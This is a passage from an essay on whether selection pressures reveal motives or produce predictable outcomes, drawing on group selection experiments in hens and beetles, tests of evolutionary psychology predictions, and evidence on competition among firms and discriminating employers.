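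Choosing the best individual hens can have the opposite effect. Ellen, Rodenburg and colleagues (2014), in *The prospects of selection for social genetic effects to improve welfare*, explain this by counting what a hen's genes do to her cage mates as well as to her:

total effect = D + (n − 1)S

D is the effect of a hen's genes on her own survival, S is their effect on each cage mate, and n is the number of hens in the cage. Suppose, with invented numbers, that genes for aggression add 10 days to a hen's own life and take 2 days from each of her eight cage mates. The total effect is 10 − (8 × 2), or −6 days. A breeder who picks the longest-lived hens will pick the aggressive ones, and average survival will fall.

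Ellen and colleagues also applied the theory to measured genetic values for crossbred hens. With equally strong selection, the theory predicts that selecting individuals from cages of unrelated hens would shorten survival by 8.1 days per generation, while selecting whole cages of full sisters would lengthen it by 24.1 days.

A popular account, Prosocial World's *Truth and Reconciliation for Group Selection*, says that Muir also bred from the most productive hen in each cage and ended up with "a nation of psychopaths". Muir, Bijma and Schinckel (2013), in *Multilevel selection with kin and non-kin groups, experimental results with Japanese quail*, likewise write that individual selection worsened the hens' survival. But Muir used unselected hens as the control in his 1996 report, and Ellen and colleagues mention only an unselected line and a commercial one in a later comparison, so it is unclear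 whether Muir ever bred group-selected and individually selected lines side by side.

Results were more modest when Ellen and colleagues tried a related method at a commercial breeding company. They housed each breeding candidate alone and judged it by how long its relatives survived in family cages. In the three generations with a control group, the selected hens lived 13 days longer than the controls, then 12 days less, then 19 days longer. Hens have to breed before anyone knows how long their relatives will live, so selection was weak. Survival also depended heavily on the housing.

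### Was the consensus too strong?

By the 1970s many biologists regarded group selection as weak or unnecessary. Goodnight lists twelve laboratory studies of it, on organisms including beetles, cress plants and soil microbes, and all found a significant response. Failed experiments may have gone unpublished, but the responses were larger than the early models suggested.

Part of the reason is that those models often mixed the members of successful groups before forming new ones. Wade kept the founders of each new group together, so differences between groups could build up. The models also usually gave each gene a fixed effect, but how a beetle's genes affect population size depends on which other beetles it lives with.

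Goodnight tested this with communities of two beetle species, selecting whole communities for traits such as population size. The selected communities diverged, but the differences disappeared when Goodnight separated the species. Adding an unselected partner species restored the differences in how many beetles emigrated, but not in population size. For population size, selection had apparently changed how the two species affected each other, which selecting individuals of one species could not have done.

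Prosocial World argues that such experiments had almost no influence on most evolutionary biologists. Some caution was justified because Wade and Muir replaced unsuccessful groups on schedule, which may rarely happen in nature. The experiments are therefore weak evidence about how common group selection is in the wild. But they show that it is powerful when whole groups are replaced, and the claim that groups hardly matter was too strong for those cases.

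### Kin selection and multilevel selection

Muir's caged hens had the same father, so a critic could say that the experiment showed kin selection, in which a gene spreads by helping relatives who carry copies of it. Hamilton's rule states that altruism spreads if

rb > c

where c is the cost to the altruist, b is the benefit to others and r is their relatedness. Multilevel selection theory instead compares selection within groups with selection between them.

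Both methods give the same answer in the two-group example. Goodnight argues that r is more generally the share of all variation that lies between groups. If altruists count as 1 and selfish members as 0, the total variance is 0.25 and the variance between the groups is 0.09, so r is 0.36. The benefit is 2 and the cost is 0.2, so r times the benefit is 0.72, which exceeds the cost, and altruists increase. Their share rises by (0.72 − 0.2) × 0.25 divided by the average of 1.9 offspring, or 6.8 percentage points, the same as 8.5 minus 1.7.

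Relatedness can therefore explain why selection between groups works. Muir and colleagues kept Japanese quail in cages of 16, either with half-siblings or with unrelated birds, and selected for weight. In the family cages, weight rose by 1.30 grams per round of selection and 6.6% of the birds died, compared with 0.13 grams and 8.5% in the other cages. Relatives tend to be alike, so family cages differed more from each other.

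Gardner concludes that kin and group selection are two ways of describing one process and that the long debate was "largely over nothing". Van Veelen (2020), in *The group selection–inclusive fitness equivalence claim*, argues instead that some group selection is not kin selection and that Hamilton's rule sometimes predicts the wrong direction of selection. Part of the disagreement is about how to define the rule's benefit (b) and cost (c). The rule can be made to fit nearly anything if b and c are averages calculated from the whole population after the fact, but it can fail if they are fixed values measured beforehand, for example when help is useful only if several animals give it.

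Martins and Nomura reviewed 94 studies of models in this area, 68 of which discussed whether the two accounts are equivalent. Of those 68, only 12 called them equivalent without qualification, 14 accepted the mathematics but thought the explanations different, 39 said it depended on the case, and 3 rejected equivalence. One person did all the classifying, but outright rejection seems rare.

Even when the sums agree, researchers can't infer the cause from them. Suppose that large animals survive better whatever group they are in, and that one group happens to have more of them. That group will grow faster, and the Price equation will show a difference between groups, even though group membership had no effect. To test whether group membership matters, researchers compare individuals of the same size in different groups.

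The dispute intensified again in 2010, when Martin Nowak, Corina Tarnita and Edward O. Wilson published *The evolution of eusociality* in *Nature*. They argued that the mathematics of kin selection works only under narrow assumptions and that ordinary models of natural selection can replace it. In their view, close relatedness was a consequence rather than a cause of insect societies.

*Nature* published several replies in 2011. One, signed by 137 researchers, defended the theory as general and cited its successful predictions, especially about sex ratios. William Hughes and colleagues had already reported evidence in 2008 that high relatedness came first. In all eight groups of eusocial bees, wasps and ants they studied, ancestral females probably mated with only one male, which makes sisters close relatives. In 2015 Xiaoyun Liao, Stephen Rong and David Queller varied relatedness in the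 2010 paper's model, which the paper itself had not done, and found that eusociality evolved more easily when relatedness was higher. This is strong evidence against the claim that relatedness does not matter, but it doesn't settle which mathematics is more useful.

A forecaster can use either method, but both need the same facts. The first is what is copied or replaced as a unit, which for AI might be a model, a developer or a behaviour. The forecaster then has to measure how much those units differ, and how quickly unsuccessful ones disappear compared with how quickly selfish variants spread inside them. Wynne-Edwards had none of these measurements for starlings or grouse.

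## Does selection tell us the motive? Evolutionary psychology

Muir's selection of whole cages greatly reduced deaths among the hens, but the survival figures don't show what changed in the birds. They may have become calmer, more timid or less interested in pecking. Any of these changes would have kept cage mates alive and led Muir to breed from the family. People who infer human motives from human evolution have the same difficulty, because selection acts only on a motive's effects.

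Evolutionary psychologists try to explain how the mind works today by asking which problems our ancestors had to solve. As in other selection arguments, they typically start by claiming that an inherited feature of the mind spread because people who had it left more descendants. They then go a step further and identify that feature as a particular motive, such as wanting a rich partner.

Symons (1990) stresses in *Adaptiveness and Adaptation* that calling a trait an adaptation is a claim about the past. Even if such a claim is right, it does not establish the motive, because several motives could have produced the same behaviour.

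### Drives and fitness

In *The Past Explains the Present*, Tooby and Cosmides (1990) warn against treating the "goal" of evolution as the goal of the organism. A newly hatched greylag goose, for example, follows the first large moving thing that stays close by. In the wild this is nearly always its mother, so the habit keeps goslings safe, but a gosling that first meets a person will follow the person. Human emotions may work similarly. Tooby and Cosmides suggest that vindictive anger functions to deter people from doing harm, but an angry person may only want to hurt the offender, without thinking about deterrence.

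The taste for sugar once led people to ripe fruit and honey when food was often scarce. It now leads them to cheap chocolate, as Yudkowsky notes in an essay on the website Read the Sequences. Contraception shows even more clearly that drives can diverge from fitness, because it prevents the pregnancies that made the desire for sex spread. If people aimed to leave as many descendants as possible, few would buy contraceptives, and men would compete to donate to sperm banks.

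Some evolutionary biologists disagreed and saw people as flexible maximisers of fitness, who do whatever works best in present conditions. Tooby and Cosmides quote Austin Hughes, who thought it "very weak methodologically" to explain present behaviour by past advantages. A defender of this view could argue that having fewer children now leads to more grandchildren, because parents can give each child more. In 2012 Anna Goodman, Ilona Koupil and David Lawson tested this with records of about 14,000 people born in Uppsala, Sweden, between 1915 and 1929, and of their descendants. Children from small families did better at school and earned more, but having a small family did not lead to more descendants in later generations.

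Bayes' rule, which describes how evidence should change the odds between two explanations, shows why past success reveals so little about motives:

odds of A over B after the evidence = odds before × P(behaviour if A) / P(behaviour if B)

Let A be love for a child and B a wish for relief from the child's crying. If both motives led ancestral parents to feed their children equally reliably, the fraction is 1 and the odds don't change. Similarly, different goals can fit the same AI training equally well. To tell the motives apart, we need a situation where they lead to different actions. For example, a parent who only wanted quiet would accept earplugs instead of feeding the child.

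Predicting only behaviour is safer because it doesn't require choosing between these motives. The prediction still depends on present conditions resembling past ones in the ways that matter.

### The charge of storytelling

In 1979 Lewontin and the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould published a famous attack on explanations of this kind. They compared many traits to spandrels, the tapering spaces left over where a dome rests on arches. The spandrels of St Mark's in Venice are a side effect of the arches, though their mosaics are so fine that a visitor might think the architect designed the building around them. Gould and Lewontin complained that biologists too readily assumed that each trait had a purpose, accepted a story because it was plausible, and replaced it with another if it failed.

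In *Evolutionary Psychology Hypotheses Are Testable and Falsifiable*, Costello, Sedlacek and colleagues (2026) quote the central complaint that no particular use of the approach "could lead in principle to its rejection for want of evidence". They reply that rival adaptive hypotheses make different predictions, and that some have failed.

Robert Trivers's theory of parental investment holds that the sex that invests more in offspring will be choosier about mates. In most animals the female invests more, so the theory usually makes the same prediction as the idea that females are choosy by nature. But in Mormon crickets and some pipefish the male invests more, and males are the choosier sex, as the theory predicts.

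Other hypotheses did badly. Edward O. Wilson suggested in the 1970s that genes linked to male homosexuality might persist because gay men help their relatives raise children. A man shares half as many genes with a niece or nephew as with his own child, so to make up for forgoing two children, he would have to add four nieces or nephews who would not otherwise have survived. Costello and colleagues found no evidence of help close to that scale. Studies in Samoa found that *fa'afafine*, who are male at birth, live in a feminine role and are attracted to men, were more willing than other men to help nieces and nephews. Studies of gay men in several industrialised countries found no such difference, and one found that gay men gave their siblings less money than heterosexual men did.

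Another hypothesis was that men evolved to be more willing to rape when they lack other chances to reproduce. In a study of 156 young men, those with more consensual partners were more likely to report having used force, the opposite of the prediction. Men may not answer such questions honestly, but two later studies found the same pattern.

These failures show that Gould and Lewontin's charge does not hold for specific hypotheses, but it has more force against the framework as a whole. Costello and colleagues accept that researchers can revise a failed hypothesis and keep the broader theory. For example, psychologists first expected that rumours of promiscuity would always harm a woman's chances with men. Later research found this effect only among men looking for a long-term partner, and the theorists added that distinction. Scientists in every field make such revisions, but the revised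 hypothesis is an accommodation of known results until somebody tests it on new data.

### What men and women want in a partner

*Sex differences in human mate preferences* (Buss, 1989) tested five predictions in 37 samples from 33 countries, with more than 10,000 participants. Women have to invest more in each child, at least through pregnancy, so Buss expected them to care more than men about a partner's earning power and ambition. He expected men to care more than women about youth and good looks, as signs of fertility, and about chastity, as a sign that any children would be their own.

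Women rated "good financial prospects" as more important than men did in 36 of the 37 samples, and men rated "good looks" as more important in 34. If each sample were a coin toss, the chance of 36 or more matching the prediction would be about 1 in 4 billion. Cultures influence each other, so the true chance is higher, but luck is still a very unlikely explanation. The prediction that men would value chastity more than women did worse. Men valued it significantly more in 23 samples, with no significant difference in the other 14.

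In *Sex Differences in Mate Preferences Across 45 Countries*, Walter, Conroy-Beam and colleagues (2020) repeated much of the test with 14,399 new participants. They registered their analysis plan in advance and asked people to rate their ideal long-term partner on scales from 1 to 7.

| Trait in an ideal partner | Women's average | Men's average |
|---|---|---|
| Good financial prospects | 5.48 | 5.11 |
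| Physical attractiveness | 5.56 | 5.85 |
| Kindness | 6.23 | 6.12 |
| Intelligence | 6.03 | 5.92 |
| Health | 6.10 | 6.00 |

The sex differences in preferences for money and looks went in the predicted direction but were modest, at about 0.3 standard deviations each. At that size, if a woman and a man were picked at random, the woman would want better financial prospects in a partner about 58% of the time. Both sexes asked for more kindness, intelligence and health than money or looks. The difference for financial prospects ranged from 0.12 standard deviations in Spain to 0.56 in China, where men did not put more weight on looks than women did.

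A rival theory also predicts these differences. The psychologists Alice Eagly and Wendy Wood argue that they come from men and women's roles in society. If men hold most of the well-paid jobs, women have a practical reason to want a partner who earns well, whether or not they evolved to want one. Unlike Buss's theory, this one predicts that the differences will shrink as men and women become more equal. In 1999 Eagly and Wood reanalysed Buss's data and found some support for this, especially for preferences about age.

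Walter and colleagues tested the same idea with six measures of gender equality. Couples were closer in age in countries that were more equal, and this held for all six measures. But only one of the 30 tests on the five preferences in the table gave a significant result, and if the tests were independent, one or two would do so by chance. This counts against the role theory, though not decisively, because national statistics may be a poor measure of an individual's prospects and no country in the sample had complete equality.

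A more specific evolutionary prediction failed in the same study. Earlier researchers had predicted that people would value good looks more in countries with more infectious disease, because looks might reveal health. They found this pattern in Buss's data, but Walter and colleagues did not find it in theirs.

Buss correctly predicted the direction of the sex differences in how much people value money and looks in a partner, but he didn't predict their size. He had already found similar differences among Americans, so the new part of the prediction was that they would hold around the world. The surveys don't show the motive behind these preferences. A woman who wants a partner with good prospects may find success attractive in itself, or she may have worked out what it costs to raise children.

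### Preferences over the menstrual cycle

The cycle-shift hypothesis predicted that women would find masculine men more attractive during the fertile part of the menstrual cycle, especially for short relationships. Its supporters proposed that masculine men carried better genes but were less willing to help raise children. As the psychologist Martie Haselton explained in a UCLA news release (2014), ancestral women could have had "the best of both worlds" by getting help from a long-term partner and good genes from an affair timed for those fertile days.

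Early results looked good. In 2008 two leading supporters counted 18 findings, 16 of them statistically significant. But a woman can conceive on only about six days of each cycle, and most researchers estimated those days from what women remembered about their last period. Harris, Pashler and Mickes (2014) object in *Elastic analysis procedures* that the studies defined fertility in many different ways. If a researcher tries five independent definitions and there is no real effect, the chance that at least one gives a significant result is 1 − 0.95⁵, or 23%, instead of 5%. The definitions overlap, so the real figure is lower, but still above 5%.

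The study that started this line of research shows how much the definition can matter. In 1994 it reported that women in the first 20 days of their cycle preferred darker-skinned men more strongly than women later in the cycle did. Wood, Kressel and colleagues (2014), in *Meta-Analysis of Menstrual Cycle Effects on Women's Mate Preferences*, reanalysed the data using the actual chance of conceiving on each day and found a correlation of −0.02, practically zero.

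In 2014, two teams published meta-analyses, which combine the results of many studies, and reached opposite conclusions. Gildersleeve (2014), with Haselton and Melissa Fales, combined 134 effects from 50 studies and found that women's preferences shifted slightly in the predicted direction when they judged men for short relationships. Wood and colleagues combined 58 reports, 13 of them unpublished, and found little support. The few significant shifts appeared only in published studies and in those that defined the fertile phase broadly, and they became weaker over the years. Wood (2016) argued that the two teams had obtained very similar figures. If so, they disagreed mainly about whether the small average effect was real or arose because studies dated the fertile phase imprecisely and those that found no effect went unpublished.

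Looking at more of the old studies could not settle this, because they shared the same faults. In *No Compelling Evidence that Preferences for Facial Masculinity Track Changes in Women's Hormonal Status*, Jones, Hahn and colleagues (2018) instead followed 584 women, most of them for at least five weekly sessions. Earlier studies that tested the same women repeatedly and found an effect averaged 40 participants. At each session the women gave a saliva sample and chose between masculine and feminine versions of ten men's faces.

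Among the 351 women not using hormonal contraception, the preference for masculine faces did not change with the hormones that mark the fertile phase. Women on the pill were predicted to like masculine faces less, but they liked them slightly more. Women generally preferred masculine faces, and more strongly for short relationships than for long ones. In another study, which used urine tests to date ovulation in 157 women, the women found men in general more attractive when the women were fertile, and the effect was no stronger for masculine men.

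The prediction therefore failed for masculine faces, the trait with the best evidence. Some of the hypothesis's originators have since written that their early claims were probably too bold, though they still doubt that every shift is exactly zero. Haselton and Gildersleeve had also considered that the shifts might be left over from an extinct species that lived before humans. This would explain shifts that have no use today, but it would also explain away weak or missing ones, the kind of flexibility that worried Gould and Lewontin.

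### Stepchildren

The psychologists Martin Daly and Margo Wilson argued that selection would favour parents who cared more for their own children than for someone else's, and predicted that stepchildren would be more likely to be abused or killed. When Daly and Wilson began their research, police and hospital records seldom distinguished step-parents from genetic parents, so they had to compile much of the evidence themselves.

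Between 1974 and 1990, stepfathers in Canada beat to death about 322 children under five per year for every million who lived with a stepfather. The rate for genetic fathers was 2.6 per million, so the risk from stepfathers was over 120 times as high. Even so, more than 99.9% of these stepchildren were not killed in this way in any given year.

In 2000, Hans Temrin, Susanne Buchmayer and Magnus Enquist reported no such excess in Sweden. Daly and Wilson replied that the comparison ignored age. Parents who kill mostly kill young children, while most stepchildren are older, because it takes time for parents to separate and find new partners.

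Ignoring children's ages can hide a difference in risk, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that each year parents kill 4 per million of their genetic children under five, 20 per million of their stepchildren under five, and 1 per million of the older children in both groups. If 30% of the genetic children and 5% of the stepchildren are under five, the overall rates are almost the same, at 1.9 and 1.95 per million, although a young stepchild faces five times the risk of a young genetic child. When Daly and Wilson took age into account, young stepchildren in Sweden were also at greater risk.

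The original Canadian ratio is probably too high as a general estimate. In 2019 Gavin Nobes and colleagues found in newer British data that the risk to young stepchildren was about 16 times that to genetic children. The ratio fell to about 6 when they adjusted for age, because stepfathers tend to be younger and young men are more violent. They found no extra risk for children above the age of four. Some men recorded as stepfathers in the homicide data also did not live with the child, so using the number of resident stepfathers to calculate the rate exaggerates it.

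People who form stepfamilies may differ from other parents in ways that explain part of the remaining difference in abuse rates. A stronger test is to compare stepchildren and genetic children within the same family, because the same adult is raising both. In small American studies of abusive families with both, the parents usually abused only the stepchildren, which supports Daly and Wilson.

The prediction of greater risk to stepchildren got the direction right, at least for young children. That doesn't show that men have evolved a motive to kill stepchildren, and Daly and Wilson didn't think they had, since a man who kills his partner's child is likely to lose the partner and go to prison. They thought that parental love makes people patient with a crying or difficult child, and that step-parents on average feel less of that love. Fatal violence would then be a rare and harmful side effect.

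### Sons, daughters and status

In 1973 Trivers and the mathematician Dan Willard predicted that mothers in good condition would have more sons and mothers in poor condition more daughters. In many mammals a strong male can father many young while a weak one fathers none, but nearly all females breed. As an invented example, suppose a strong son leaves 3 offspring and a weak son 1, while a strong daughter leaves 2.2 and a weak daughter 1.8. If mothers pass on their condition, a strong mother has more grandchildren through a son and a weak mother has more through a daughter.

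The evidence from animals is mixed. Dominant red deer on the island of Rum had more sons, as predicted, but the pattern disappeared as the population grew.

Trivers and Willard suggested that the effect in humans might follow social and economic status. About 51% of babies are boys, and the share varies so little that only very large studies can test their suggestion. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.3 percentage points between two groups, a study needs roughly 435,000 births in each.

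In 2007 Douglas Almond and Lena Edlund examined 48 million births to white mothers in the United States. As predicted, married and better-educated mothers had a higher share of sons, but only by fractions of a percentage point. Martin Kolk and Sebastian Schnettler later studied around three million births in Swedish national registers and found no relationship between the sex ratio and income, wealth, education or occupation. The American mothers may have differed in some way that the Swedish study did not measure, or marriage may be linked to the sex ratio for reasons unrelated to selection.

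Small studies have reported much larger effects. Satoshi Kanazawa extended the idea to beauty, arguing that it helped daughters more than sons. He reported in 2007 that 56% of very attractive Americans' children were daughters, compared with 48% for everyone else. His sample contained about 3,000 people. Even if he had split it into two equal groups, the standard error of the difference would have been 1.8 percentage points, several times larger than any plausible effect. The statisticians Andrew Gelman and David Weakliem pointed out that Kanazawa could also have divided people by attractiveness in several ways. They checked the children of celebrities on *People* magazine's lists of the most beautiful people and found 157 girls and 172 boys, a slightly higher proportion of boys than usual.

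The prediction for humans held at best partly in the American data and failed in the Swedish data. Even if the effect is real, it is too small to help predict the sex of anyone's children.

### Broad predictions and narrow ones

The predictions that held compared men with women, or step-parents with genetic parents. These groups are easy to tell apart, and researchers stated the direction of the expected difference in advance and tested it in several countries. The predictions that failed or remain doubtful were about small differences that depended on the day of the cycle, the kind of relationship or the local level of disease. Researchers testing these also had more freedom to choose a definition that gave a positive result. The prediction about chastity falls in between, because the question was simple but the answer depended on the culture.

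Some published effects in evolutionary psychology have turned out smaller when retested, as have effects in other fields. In replications across the social and behavioural sciences published in 2026, the median correlation was 0.10, compared with 0.25 in the original studies, and about half of the findings replicated. Costello and colleagues chose which well-known successes and failures to discuss, so their review can't show what share of evolutionary psychology's predictions hold up.

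Broad predictions are also easier to get right without the theory. Stories about cruel stepmothers and women who marry for money are much older than evolutionary psychology, but few people would have guessed that preferences change with the menstrual cycle. The successful predictions are therefore good evidence about behaviour but weaker evidence that reasoning from selection adds to common sense.

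At least one less obvious prediction succeeded. In 1992 Irwin Silverman and Marion Eals reasoned that if ancestral women did most of the gathering, women today should be better than men at remembering where things are. The claim was risky because men scored higher on many of the spatial tests then in use, but later studies generally supported it. However, the prediction was about an ability, and it would hold whatever the gatherers' motives were.

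## Do the losers disappear? Firms and traders

Selection among firms is easier to check than selection among our ancestors, because governments and tax offices record when firms open, grow and close, while nobody recorded how many children our ancestors had. Economists have used selection to argue that business owners' motives hardly matter. Whatever the owners want, competition removes firms that lose money, so the survivors look as if they had set out to maximize profit. This holds only if the losing firms disappear soon enough to matter.

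### Alchian and Friedman

The standard economic model assumes that a firm chooses the price and output that maximize its profit. By the 1940s economists had asked businessmen how they set prices, and many said they added a customary margin to their costs.

Alchian's *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* (1950) defended the model as useful without defending its account of how people make decisions. When the future is uncertain, each choice has a range of possible results, so nobody can simply pick the choice that will turn out most profitable. The market still selects firms by their results. Alchian compares them to thousands of travellers who leave Chicago on randomly chosen roads, only one of which has petrol stations. An economist who knows which road that is can predict where the traffic will be.

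In the same way, an economist can predict the effect of higher wages even if no employer responds to them. Firms that already use less labour per machine will have lower costs and survive more often, so the average firm will come to use less labour.

Alchian argued that to survive, a firm only has to make a profit, which means doing better than its actual competitors, and "the award goes to the relatively fastest, even if all the competitors loaf". A firm may also survive by luck. Alchian borrows an example from the mathematician Émile Borel, in which two million Parisians pair off and toss a coin every second for eight hours a day, and each pair stops when the players are level again. After ten years, about a hundred pairs would still be playing. A long life therefore does not prove that a firm is well run.

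In 1953 Milton Friedman made the stronger claim that economists could assume firms maximise profit, because selection would make the assumption approximately true. He compared a firm to an expert billiard player, who makes shots as if calculating the angles but doesn't calculate them. He argued that a firm prospers and expands if its habits happen to match what a fully informed profit-maximiser would do. Otherwise it loses resources and can continue only with outside money.

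Suppose a town's bakeries use three methods. Two earn $40,000 and $30,000 a year, and the third loses $10,000. A fourth method, which nobody has tried, would earn $100,000. Alchian's argument predicts that the loss-making bakeries will close. Friedman's requires somebody to discover the fourth method and the others to copy it or fail. Blume and Easley (2007) point out in *Market Competition and Selection* that selection can act only on behaviour already present.

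### Winter's objections

Hodgson (1994), in *Optimisation and Evolution*, notes that Friedman's essay is still often quoted, while the main reply to it is less well known. That reply came from the economist Sidney Winter, whose dissertation became *Economic "Natural Selection" and the Theory of the Firm* (1964). Winter built simple models of an industry to see when Friedman's conclusion would follow. In *Pursuing the Evolutionary Agenda in Economics and Management Research* (2016), he writes that that conclusion depended on several assumptions Friedman had not mentioned.

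Selection can spread a successful behaviour among firms only if something like inheritance preserves it. If firms acted at random, as in Alchian's simplest model, a firm that did well this year would be no more likely to do well next year, and its growth would not spread any particular behaviour. Alchian thought that imitation served as heredity in business, but people often copy successful firms without knowing what made them successful. Winter argued that firms must follow lasting rules, such as a fixed way of setting prices, and that the market rewards only the actions these rules produce. For example, one bakery might always charge 25% more than its costs, while another works out the most profitable price. If both end up charging $5 a loaf, they earn the same and competition favours neither. Competition will eliminate the bakery with the worse rule only if conditions change and the new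 conditions last long enough to ruin it.

New firms are another problem for Friedman's argument, which concentrates on the firms that leave. Tokumaru, in *Innovation and Organization*, explains Winter's point that a less viable type of firm can remain common, or even dominate, if enough new firms of that type keep entering.

Selection can also change the conditions it operates under. When one type of firm grows, it buys more of its materials and raises their price, which may hurt that type most. The economist Edith Penrose objected in 1952 that firms also deliberately change their surroundings, so it is hard to predict which will survive. In Blume and Easley's later model of firms that grow by reinvesting profits, only profit-maximisers remain if the economy settles down, but it may not settle down, and inefficient firms can sometimes drive out efficient ones.

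Maximising expected profit may not be the best way to survive. Blume and Easley describe a model by Prajit Dutta and Roy Radner in which the firms that are worth most to their owners pay out earnings above a certain level. This limits their reserves, so a long enough run of losses eventually bankrupts them. A firm that keeps more cash is worth less to its owners but is more likely to survive.

These results show what can happen, not how often it does.

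### How large are the gaps?

If competition removed inefficient producers quickly, the remaining producers of a given product would be about equally efficient. Economists measure efficiency with total factor productivity, the amount a plant produces from a given combination of labour, machinery and materials. Chad Syverson compared the productivity of American factories within several hundred narrowly defined industries in 1977. In the average industry, the plant at the 90th percentile of productivity made about 1.9 times as much as the plant at the 10th percentile from the same measured inputs.

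In 2009 Chang-Tai Hsieh and Peter Klenow reported a ratio of about five to one in China and India. Their method gave a ratio of about three to one for the United States, where Syverson had found 1.9, so three to one is the better comparison. They estimated that if capital and labour were spread among plants as evenly as in the United States, manufacturing productivity would rise by 30–50% in China and 40–60% in India.

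Some of the gap is measurement error, especially in rich countries. A factory that fails to report some of its materials looks more productive than it is. A correction that Mark Bils, Klenow and Cian Ruane developed in 2021 reduced the estimated gains from moving resources between plants by about 20% for India and 60% for the United States.

A plant's productivity lead also fades over time. In Syverson's 2011 review of the research, a plant typically kept 60–80% of its lead after a year. At that rate, a plant that started 30% ahead of its industry would typically be only 2–10% ahead after five years. This supports Winter's worry about inheritance, since a plant that expands because it did well this year may be no more productive than average by the time its new machines arrive.

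Efficient firms tend to grow only slightly faster than others. In 2015, Giovanni Dosi and colleagues examined manufacturers in France, Germany, Britain and the United States. Productivity explained only about a fifth of the differences in growth, and recent improvements mattered more than a firm's initial productivity. Most of the rise in productivity came from firms improving rather than from better firms taking customers from worse ones.

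Selection had a much larger effect in American retail. Lucia Foster, John Haltiwanger and C. J. Krizan found in 2006 that new outlets replacing much less productive ones accounted for nearly all of the growth in retail labour productivity in the 1990s. Many of the new outlets belonged to national chains, which could copy a successful store almost exactly, and this is closer to biological inheritance than one firm imitating another from the outside.

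The strength of competition matters too. Wet concrete does not travel far, so concrete plants compete mainly with their neighbours. Syverson found that where construction was dense and customers had more plants to choose from, productivity was higher on average and varied less between plants, mostly because there were fewer very inefficient ones.

An experiment with large Indian textile firms shows how bad practices can survive. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues gave randomly chosen plants free management consulting on basics such as recording defects and keeping the stockroom in order. Productivity rose by 17% in the first year. Competition had not forced these changes earlier because tariffs kept out imports and owners were reluctant to let anyone outside the family run a plant, so a well-run firm stopped growing when it ran out of male relatives to manage new plants.

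### Profitability and productivity

Even perfect selection among firms would not necessarily favour the most efficient ones, because a firm stays open if it makes money. Suppose two concrete plants each spend $1,000 a day. One makes 12 loads and sells them for $90 each, for a profit of $80. The other makes only 10 loads but has no competitor nearby, so it charges $120 each and makes a profit of $200.

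| | Loads per day | Price per load | Revenue | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efficient plant with close rivals | 12 | $90 | $1,080 | $80 |
| Inefficient plant without close rivals | 10 | $120 | $1,200 | $200 |

If costs rise by 10%, the efficient plant starts to lose money and the inefficient one still earns $100 a day.

Most studies cannot separate the two cases because they measure output in dollars, which makes the second plant look more productive. In 2008 Foster, Haltiwanger and Syverson avoided this problem by choosing eleven products that vary little in quality, including concrete, white bread, plywood and block ice. The US census recorded physical quantities as well as revenue for these products, so the researchers could calculate each plant's prices.

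Physically efficient plants tended to charge less. Efficiency and strong demand both made a plant less likely to close, but differences in demand mattered more. New plants were slightly more efficient than established ones but charged lower prices, so the usual practice of measuring output in dollars understated their contribution to productivity. Selection favoured profitable plants, which were only sometimes the efficient ones.

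A forecaster who says that competition will make an industry efficient assumes that efficiency is the main source of profit. But a good location, a well-known brand, a patent or a friendly regulator can also keep a firm in business. Selection acts on the firm as a whole, so bad practices can spread along with good ones. *Evolutionary Logics of Strategy and Organization* (2017) describes research by William Barnett in which large organisations have advantages that protect them from failure even when they are weak competitors. As a result, the large organisations that survive may be weaker competitors than the surviving small ones.

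### Employers who discriminate

In *The Economics of Discrimination* (1957), Gary Becker treated prejudice as a taste that employers pay to indulge. If Black workers earn $18 an hour and equally productive white workers earn $20, an employer who hires 100 white workers for 2,000 hours a year pays $400,000 more than one who hires 100 Black workers. In a competitive market, unprejudiced employers should be able to charge less, expand and eventually drive out or buy out the others.

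The pressure on prejudiced employers weakens as the pay gap closes. Once there are enough unprejudiced employers to hire all the Black workers, competition among those employers raises the workers' wage from $18 to $20. A prejudiced employer can then hire an all-white workforce at no extra cost. Becker's theory therefore predicts that the pay gap will close, but not that every prejudiced employer will fail.

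The sociologist Devah Pager made the first direct test of whether employers that discriminate fail. In 2004 Pager and colleagues sent matched groups of young men with equivalent CVs to apply in person for entry-level jobs in New York City. Pager later checked whether about 170 audited employers were still operating in 2010. Of the employers that had treated the Black applicant worse, 36% had closed, compared with 17% of the rest.

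The difference is in the direction Becker predicted, but the study was small and does not show that discrimination caused the closures. Managers who hire on a hunch may also run other parts of the business badly, and the six years included a severe recession. Each employer also saw only one set of applicants, so some of those classed as discriminating may have just preferred one candidate that day. Random errors of this kind would usually make the measured difference smaller than the true one.

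In 2014, Andrea Weber and Christine Zulehner found a similar pattern among new Austrian firms. Firms that started with an unusually low share of women for their industry closed about 18 months sooner than those with a typical share. The low-share firms that survived hired more women over time, so part of the change came from firms changing their behaviour rather than from selection between firms.

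Even the large difference in closure rates in Pager's study would eliminate discriminating employers slowly. The annual closure rate works out to about 7.2% for discriminating employers and 3.1% for the others. If discriminating employers began as half of all firms and no new ones appeared, their share would take about 106 years to fall to 1%, according to the formula for the speed of selection given earlier.

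In a 2022 study, Patrick Kline, Evan Rose and Christopher Walters tested much larger employers. They sent more than 83,000 fictitious applications to jobs at 108 of the largest American companies, randomly giving each applicant a distinctively Black or white name. Employers contacted applicants with Black names 2.1 percentage points less often, a relative difference of about 9%. The gap varied widely between companies, and the fifth that discriminated most accounted for nearly half of the contacts that Black applicants lost. The researchers identified 23 companies as discriminating against Black applicants, using a test designed so that no more than about 5% of the companies it picked out would be false alarms.

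Companies with larger racial gaps tended to be less profitable, which fits Becker's theory. But many of these companies had survived for decades, and the gaps persisted throughout the experiment. Discriminating probably costs a company little if it has a strong brand and thousands of applicants, and the manager who screens applicants may not be the one who loses the money.

| Study | Sample | Result |
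|---|---|---|
| Pager, 2016 | About 170 New York employers | 36% of discriminating employers closed within six years, and 17% of the others |
| Weber and Zulehner, 2014 | New firms in Austria | Firms with unusually few women closed about 18 months sooner |
| Kline, Rose and Walters, 2022 | 108 large US companies, over 83,000 applications | 2.1-point gap in contacts, larger at less profitable companies |

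Becker's prediction was partly right. The studies support its direction, but more than sixty years after his book appeared, employers who discriminate have not disappeared, even among leading American companies.

### Traders with mistaken beliefs

Financial markets should be an easier case. Traders don't have to build factories, and their wealth grows or shrinks directly with the quality of their judgement. Friedman argued in the 1950s that speculators who made currency prices less stable would have to buy high and sell low, and so would lose their money. Other economists extended the reasoning to shares, arguing that better forecasters would accumulate wealth, their trades would carry more weight, and prices would become accurate.

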